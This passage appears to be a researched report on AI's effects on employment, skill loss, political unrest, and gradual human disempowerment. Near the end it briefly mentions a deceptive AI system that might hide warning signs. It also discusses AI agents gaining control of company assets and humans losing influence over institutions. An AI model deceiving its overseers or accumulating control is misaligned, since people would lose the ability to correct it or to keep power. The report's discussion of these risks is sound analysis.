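Workers fall behind only if jobs and openings disappear faster than people can find comparable work, as in Levy Yeyati's retraining queue. Job losses alone would not show that this is happening, because people may find comparable work as quickly as they lose their jobs.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast employers adopt automation. The report projects that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

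The clearest warning would be layoffs rising in AI-exposed occupations while people took longer to find new jobs and other occupations no longer grew fast enough to absorb them. The United States does not show this pattern now. Payroll data show no increase in the rate at which workers in exposed jobs lose them, and the wider labour market was regaining momentum in September, according to Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*.

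The signs are more worrying for young people. In the payroll data, falling employment in occupations exposed to AI lowered total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of that, leaving their total employment 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group grew.

Another warning sign would be the gap spreading to older workers. There is a slight hint of this among people aged 26 to 30. In firms with records back to 2018, their employment grew about 5 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger sample, which starts in 2021, the difference is about 7 points and unlikely to be due to chance, but it nearly disappears after adjusting for education.

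The most important evidence will take years to collect because it requires following the same people over time. In the areas hit by Chinese imports, the number of jobs recovered even though many of the original workers did not. The same could happen to people who have tried to start office careers since 2022. Employers might begin hiring graduates again in 2028 but choose that year's class, leaving those who missed out earlier in lower-paid work. Total employment would look healthy, and researchers would see the loss only in records that track individuals.

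## Whether relying on AI weakens human knowledge and skill

The claim that AI is eroding human intelligence combines four claims that need different evidence. People may put less effort into a task while AI helps them, experts may lose skills they no longer practise, beginners may never learn those skills, and the measured ability of a whole population may fall. Few researchers have studied intelligence itself. Most have tested whether people can do tasks such as solving fraction problems, finding growths in the bowel or fixing a program once the AI is gone, and the results depend a lot on how people used the AI.

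### Less effort

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all. In one, 354 Americans worked through 12 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with every answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The gap in correct answers was 0.45 standard deviations, which means the average person in the AI group did better than only about a third of the other group.

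Some of that gap may have come from how the researchers chose whom to count. They left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they checked everyone's ability beforehand. The scores were 71% and 77%, a gap of only 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

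The harm was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the AI, although the groups had done about equally well at the start. The session took only 15 minutes. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and people might try harder at work that matters to them.

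The famous study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to no tool still showed reduced connectivity.

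Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They could not tell how the researchers had corrected for chance findings among as many as 1,000 statistical tests, and they found that two passages in the paper report opposite results for quoting in the fourth session. They add that weaker brain connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tools, which does not fit the idea that handing work to any tool builds up a "cognitive debt". On the project's website, the researchers describe the findings as preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other tasks. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps them write it, but poor evidence of any lasting change in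 their brains.

### Skills that experts already have

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because clinics record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

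The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal or other trends could explain the fall. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among doctors.

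Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practised for an average of almost 28 years. They may have changed their habits instead. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Another letter in the same issue cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when they used AI.

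Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this was no real change from the start. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it but made them neither better nor worse without it, though three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at a single Japanese centre and also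 found no decline in detection in examinations done without AI.

Given the Norwegian figures, a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to the letters, say they designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials. One of the co-authors, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Norwegian trial. The fear that experts quickly lose their skills is still based mainly on one study that others have not confirmed.

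### Learning with AI

The evidence about beginners is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which supported the study, employs Tamkin and sells AI for coding.

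The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by fixing them. People also need debugging skills to check AI-written code. The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
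|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the table is more useful for deciding what to test next than as proof. Its results do fit the fractions experiment, where people who asked for hints did much better afterwards than those who asked for answers. Shen and Tamkin's participants used an older model, GPT-4o, and some spent up to 11 minutes typing questions to it. The researchers expect AI agents to harm learning more, because agents require less thought from the user.

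Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, directly compared answers with hints. They assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics using ordinary materials, GPT-4 in a normal chat window, or a modified GPT-4 tutor. The tutor used input from teachers and guided pupils with hints, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

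During practice, pupils with the normal chat window got 48% better grades than the control group, who worked without AI, and those with the tutor got 127% better grades. On a test without AI, the chat group scored 17% lower than the control group. The tutor avoided most of this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the tutor's users did no better on the test than the control group. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would therefore have greatly overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

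Convenience seems to make the problem worse. In the puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they had to work without it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who had made it onto teams for major contests that forbid AI. One explanation is that people who let AI do their practice for them don't qualify for these contests. The data show only a correlation, but they suggest that very able people can practise with AI without falling behind if they eventually have to perform without it.

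### Why some AI tutors help

Three trials published in 2026 seem to contradict one another. Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor. Pupils made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A student in the middle of a class of 100 would move up about 10 places with the Sierra Leone gain and down about 14 with the university loss.

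The Tennessee result is the easiest to understand, because pupils seldom used the tutor. It shows that offering a tutor is not enough, but it is little evidence of how well the tutor teaches. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so pupils had to use the tutor and probably had less chance to get answers and move on. University students usually study alone, so nobody is there to notice if they skip the difficult work.

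The trials may also differ in what the tutor replaced. Where schools are short of teachers and textbooks, an AI tutor can give pupils instruction they would not otherwise get, but an American student who uses AI may be giving up an hour of working through problems or talking to an instructor. The trials also measured different outcomes, with one using test scores after eight weeks and another using final course grades.

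These explanations are partly guesswork, because the trials differed in many ways. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that design matters, because pupils in the same school used the same model with different instructions. The trial in Sierra Leone had a good result, but Google was testing its own product. The stronger pupils also gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between pupils while helping them on average.

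### Whether whole populations are getting worse

Many declines in test scores began too early to be evidence that AI is making people less able. In the OECD's international tests, 15-year-olds' average mathematics score fell sharply between 2018 and 2022, but pupils took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have caused that fall. Chatbots could have made a later decline worse, but showing this requires comparing work that AI can easily do with work that it cannot.

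*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares the time students spend on word problems and graph problems, using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics programme that more than four million students use each year. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but they cannot easily do so with a problem that requires them to read and move a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

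Students were no faster in supervised tests, as they should have been if they had simply become more efficient. To find out what they had learned, the researchers examined 6,698 answers from supervised college placement tests. The odds of getting a word problem right had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who once had a 70% chance of answering correctly, this would mean about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could ask a chatbot.

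This is the best evidence so far of a large-scale decline, but the true fall in the odds on supervised tests could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers could not see who used AI, and they studied specific mathematical topics in one American programme. Their results do not show a fall in general intelligence.

For most other skills, nobody has comparable data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether new people are acquiring those skills. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. A profession could therefore look highly productive while training too few people to replace its experts.

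### Where future experts would come from

Beginners usually become experts by doing simpler work under supervision, and AI is now good at much of that work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a firm could run short of skill without noticing. Managers see AI producing plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the people who used to do it, so they hire fewer juniors and the firm saves money immediately. The problem appears years later, when something unusual goes wrong and too few people understand the system well enough to fix it. The paper offers a theory and no new data, but young people's employment has fallen in jobs exposed to AI, so the worry is more than hypothetical.

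Suppose a firm has 100 senior engineers who each stay for 20 years, so that five leave every year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become senior after ten years, which keeps the number steady. If the firm cuts junior hiring by a fifth, it still has 100 senior engineers for the next ten years. After that it gains only four a year, and the number slowly falls to 80. If the cut lasts only five years, the number falls to 95. A brief reduction in hiring does limited damage, but by the time a firm notices the effects of a long one, it needs another ten years to train replacements.

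The firm may not miss senior engineers if AI can do their work reliably by then. Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, takes this kind of view in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work Quake*, saying that preserving human skills "won't be a problem" and comparing today's worries with earlier ones about calculators and spell checkers. In the same collection, James Hutson of Lindenwood University considers the erosion of critical skills a serious risk. The calculator comparison works where a tool is almost always right and people can tell when it isn't, but not for legal advice or a complex program, where it takes expertise to spot a mistake. Losing expertise could also make it harder for people to keep control of AI.

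Even if employers keep hiring, people may decide that becoming an expert is no longer worth the effort. In the autumn of 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, anonymously surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

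DeepTech's Chinese-language article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports on an MIT mathematics department survey in which more than three quarters of respondents said the speed of AI was sapping their motivation for research. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind competitors in publishing.

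The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Those who said they may leave also might not do so. But the answers came in before November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so people may be more worried now. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) sees students staying away as a greater danger to the subject than AI's ability to do mathematics.

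Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, are more hopeful. *Mathematics of the Future* argues that society will still need people who understand mathematics, judge what matters and explain it to others. They want departments to stop treating published papers as decisive proof of ability, since AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. Departments would instead judge what a person understands through talks, discussions and oral examinations. This would give young mathematicians a reason to learn, though it would not create more academic posts.

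### Whether slower development would help

Slowing frontier development would not undo the harm that researchers have measured so far, and for school algebra it would come several years too late. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 and the programmers used GPT-4o, and students already have better models than either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. It suggests that the older versions could already handle most coursework.

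A slowdown could help more in fields where AI cannot yet do an expert's work. Mathematical research was largely such a field until 2026, and a few more years would have let more students finish their training and find posts under the old conditions. But Etingof and Gerovitch think that mathematicians would have to change how they teach and do research "even if AI progress stopped today". A slowdown alone would therefore mostly delay deskilling, and preventing it would depend on how schools and employers used the extra time.

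Schools could start with supervised examinations, which would show who has learned the material and give students a reason to do the practice themselves. They could also choose AI tutors that give hints, have teachers lead their use, and judge the tutors by what students can do afterwards without AI. None of this requires new technology, and much of it could be in place within a year or two.

Employers could keep some work for beginners to do without AI, even when AI would be faster, and have them explain the code or contracts it drafts. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with AI switched off and track doctors' results separately with and without it. A law firm or a software company could do the same. The obstacle is cost, because the firm pays for the slower work and may then lose the trained employee to a competitor.

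It will take much longer to learn whether these measures produce competent experts. Someone who starts training as a surgeon in 2027 will not be working independently for many years, and researchers will have to test the same people repeatedly to see what they can do without AI. The Norwegian trial took more than three and a half years to follow 13 doctors, all of whom had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

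## Whether rapid job loss causes political unrest

People who expect AI to destabilise societies usually argue that machines will take over people's work, and that those who lose income or status will blame somebody and then strike, riot or vote for extreme parties. Each step can fail, because displaced workers may find other jobs, blame themselves or give up on politics. Economists have good evidence that automation has led to riots and changed votes, but it is about farm and factory workers, and none of the main studies compares fast automation with slow.

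### From lost work to anger

Industrial robots can reduce employment in one country but not in another. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norwegian workers, cites an estimate that each robot reduced US employment by three workers. In Germany, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for them. In Norway, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots made workers 2.6% more likely to say they feared being replaced by a machine. The researchers found it hard to say whether that is a large effect.

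Anger does not always lead to action either. IFOW, a British institute that studies work, summarises research on the "losers of automation", which found that people who feared losing social status turned to the radical right, while those already in hardship tended towards political apathy. The finding is tentative because individuals' fear of automation is hard to measure. If it is right, the number of jobs lost is a poor guide to unrest, since many more people may fear losing theirs.

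### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

The clearest case of machines causing violence is the Swing riots, named after a fictitious leader, Captain Swing. They began in August 1830 with arson, looting and machine-breaking by farm workers in Kent, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

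Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, counted the machines mentioned in newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one. That comparison could mislead in either direction. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil between parishes to isolate the effect of the machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had seen no more unrest than others before 1830, but farmers there bought more machines, and those parishes then had more riots. By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison.

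The larger figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines were never recorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine therefore stands for several unrecorded ones, which inflates the estimated effect per machine. The soil data are good evidence that machines caused riots, but weaker evidence of how many riots they caused.

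Machines were not the only cause of the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth also points to a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, and landowners' enclosure of common land where labourers used to keep animals. It is also hard to draw a lesson about speed from the riots, because they came after decades of mechanisation. The first threshing machine dates from 1786, and adoption accelerated after 1810.

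The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet the rioters may have slowed the technology. According to an earlier draft of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where they had rioted.

### Robots and votes

Workers in modern democracies can vote against the people they blame. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs similar people had held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast each country was installing robots. Using only current jobs would have missed people such as a welder who had lost work to a robot and now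 drove a van.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' employer. That gap is large, given that average support was about 5%. The more exposed voters also felt worse off, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with democracy, so the study supports several steps of the chain. The link remained after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration and other known causes. But the exposure measure relies partly on people's skills and demographic characteristics, which also influence votes in other ways. Stanig told PsyPost that automation is one of many causes of the political shift.

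In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen examined whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had gained since 2011. Recent local troubles could have affected both the industries and the votes, so they repeated the calculation using each area's 1980 industries. For each extra robot per thousand workers, Trump gained about 1.3 percentage points over Mitt Romney's 2012 share of the two-party vote.

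They then calculated how three close states would have voted if exposure to robots had grown less. The table gives Trump's margin as a percentage of votes, and a minus sign means Hillary Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | 10% less robot growth | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
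| Clinton's electoral votes (270 to win) | 232 | 248 | 258 | 278 |

Clinton would have won only if robot growth had almost stopped, and then by a hundredth of a percentage point in Pennsylvania. When Frey and colleagues compared counties within the same state without using the 1980 industries, the effect was less than half as large. With an effect that small, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. A second check, based on robots in Europe, was too imprecise in its fullest version to rule out zero effect. Robots probably increased Trump's vote, but the claim that they decided the election is much less certain. A swing towards a radical candidate is also quite different from a riot, because elections are how a democracy is supposed to deal with grievances.

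### Would office workers react in the same way?

Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines destroyed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and created no new skilled jobs. Later changes, such as the automation of telephone exchanges, were more gradual and affected a small part of the workforce. AI's effect on jobs has so far been more like that of telephone automation, but it would be more like that of threshing machines if AI took over most office work within a few years.

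Threshing machines also led to much less rioting where workers could leave for other work. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Displaced office workers today can often move to another kind of office job, but AI may be taking over those jobs too. An accountant who is laid off and cannot become an analyst or an administrator has few other options, as did a labourer who lived far from any factory.

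Office workers probably have more savings than farm labourers had in 1830, and they can vote, which most of those labourers could not. But they may not vote as factory workers did. Frey and colleagues found that Trump did worse in areas with more graduates, even after controlling for exposure to robots. Stanig suspects that European workers turned right partly because unions had declined. If he is right, the political direction of workers' anger depends on who organises it. Graduates who lose their jobs might as easily join a left-wing movement, or one against AI itself.

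### What Americans were angry about in 2026

Some Americans are already anxious about AI and work. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just beginning. Some worried that they would spend years training and go into debt, only for AI to eliminate the jobs. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, hears similar fears from students, including skilled programmers.

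Unions have mostly raised such fears in bargaining. In May the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections, along with demands on pay, health care and hybrid work (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). In early November, LabourStart's union news page, *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, carried reports on bargaining over AI in Canada and on a Ghanaian politician's call for laws on AI job losses.

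The most visible anger, though, was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In the November midterm elections, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, a Democrat unseated a Republican senator with advertisements about "Data Center Darline", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Groups that favour faster AI development spent money on the elections but struggled to win, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

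CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. These results probably differ because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. The economy was the most important issue for about four in ten voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

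Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records in favour of AI. This is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt them without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, and voters were turning against the party that year anyway.

People who oppose data centres mention electricity bills, water and the environment, and a town can address those complaints without saving any office jobs. But anger about data centres overlaps with anger about job loss. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Mamo thought voters were angry more because the world "was spinning faster and less and less in their control" than about any one thing AI was doing. This is closer to a complaint about pace than about unemployment.

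Others protest because they fear that AI will kill everyone. A September rally in San Francisco drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). A month later the organisers joined a much broader coalition for a national walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes a warning about human extinction, and the walkout's partners include a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March. Speakers in Boston planned to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

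People support a freeze on AI development for different reasons, so the size of a protest calling for one would be a poor measure of anger over jobs. Researchers could learn more by comparing unrest in places where AI has eliminated many jobs and places where it has eliminated few, as Caprettini and Voth did with threshing machines.

### What could make unrest less likely

On an LSE blog, Caprettini and Voth suggest that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative employment "instead of constraining the pace of technology adoption". Their results support the suggestion about employment, but they did not test whether poor relief, the welfare system of the time, reduced the effect of machines on riots. Unemployment insurance probably helps because it replaces some of the lost income, but it does less for people who have lost status or who fear what comes next.

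Regional concentration of job losses seems to matter more for riots than for votes. Riots need many people, and in 1830 there was more unrest in densely populated parishes and in those near the first riot. A voter can act alone, and Anelli and colleagues found signs of distress and dissatisfaction among exposed individuals that comparisons of whole regions missed. AI could therefore affect elections even without causing economic decline concentrated in particular regions.

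Most of the American jobs missing so far are ones that employers never offered, which may also affect the risk of unrest. A factory closure gives hundreds of people the same grievance on the same day, and they already know each other. A graduate who sends 200 applications without success cannot tell whether AI, interest rates or a weak CV is to blame, and has no colleagues to protest with. This makes strikes and riots less likely, but governments may still lose votes. Anelli and colleagues classified people by the jobs that others like them used to hold, so their measure includes some people who were never hired as well as some who were laid off. It does not show which group reacted more strongly.

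### A plan to use unrest to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest to win a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI research, because they think such a ban may be necessary for human survival. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to frighten the public into supporting a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive AI system might give no warning.

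Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that it could unite unions across borders, and perhaps small businesses, behind a demand to stop frontier AI. But the job losses would have to be sudden, because if they were gradual, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "[w]orkers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." The plan may therefore require its supporters to speed up automation for a while and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections and a universal basic income.

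The research on voting gives reasons to doubt this. If fear moves people to act but hardship makes them apathetic, taking away their income support could weaken the movement. European voters exposed to robots turned to the radical right, and nationalist governments seem unlikely to negotiate a worldwide ban. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that automation could bring an authoritarian backlash, raise international tensions and leave more skilled, unemployed people willing to misuse AI. But they argue that trying to slow automation instead would probably fail, because it is hard to build a coalition before workers face a clear threat. The 2026 walkout and ballot results suggest that building one may be easier than they think, although opponents of data centres have won local votes and nothing close to a ban on research.

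The backlash could also come too late, since companies may build dangerous AI before most employers use AI at all. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop funding AI development unless it earns money, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. Yet investors have funded several generations of frontier models while overall employment has held up, and a company can use a dangerous model in its own research without selling it.

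The ethical objection is that the plan harms workers now to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is "ethically dubious", but they argue that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because almost everyone benefits in the long run. That defence does not fit their plan, because a ban would cut off many of the long-run benefits that are supposed to justify the harm. Campaigners who opposed unemployment support to make people angry would also be using those people's suffering as a tool, whereas a firm that automates to save money is not trying to make its former employees suffer.

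The plan would also need secrecy. One group would have to speed up automation while another won the trust of the workers whom automation hurt. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy could undermine itself if the public found out. A union that learned its allies had helped eliminate its members' jobs would have little reason to work with them again, even on a ban both sides wanted.

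## How the loss of human work could threaten human survival

Societies have survived mass unemployment, riots and revolutions, so job loss is unlikely to end humanity on its own. It could still be an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes such a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives the example of a war that pushes countries to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Mass unemployment could also raise the risk, for example if a government under pressure from angry voters dropped safety rules to speed up economic growth.

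In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them, and that AI could end that dependence. People would then slowly lose influence over all three, even if no AI system rebelled or wanted power.

### Why institutions look after people

A state needs people to pay taxes, fight in its army and run its offices, which is one reason states came to provide schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may protect them more than elections do. Their evidence includes rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and have less reason to listen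 to their citizens.

Norway is a counterexample, since it has plenty of oil money and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it has always needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army. No state has ever been able to do without people, so history offers no real test of how well laws and elections would protect people in a state that didn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues make this point themselves, and it weakens their case as well as their critics'.

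### Whether people would still own everything

If AI could do nearly all intellectual work, states could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and replace many soldiers and police officers with machines. People may start to lose their economic importance even before AI can do their work, because companies and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. Young mathematicians who are thinking of leaving their field may be an early example.

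Tom Davidson, a critic of the argument, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would no longer earn wages, but points out that they would still own the machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between endlessly copied systems might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson concedes that a small fraction of people would end up with most of the money.

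In the comments, Kulveit replies that property is safe only as long as a state enforces it, so people without wages would depend on the state even more. Another commenter adds that someone who lives only on savings may starve if they lose them, while a worker could still earn a living. People who are rich when a rapid change begins can also lose their position, as the English landed aristocracy did when it lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

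Owners might also hand over control to AI voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal structure in which AI agents act through companies that people own. It notes that an owner might pay an AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Each such deal could make business sense while moving a little more of the economy out of human control.

Davidson is probably right that owners as a group would keep their income for some time. But people who own almost nothing would lose their influence whether it passed to machines or to shareholders.

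### Whether competition would force people to hand over control

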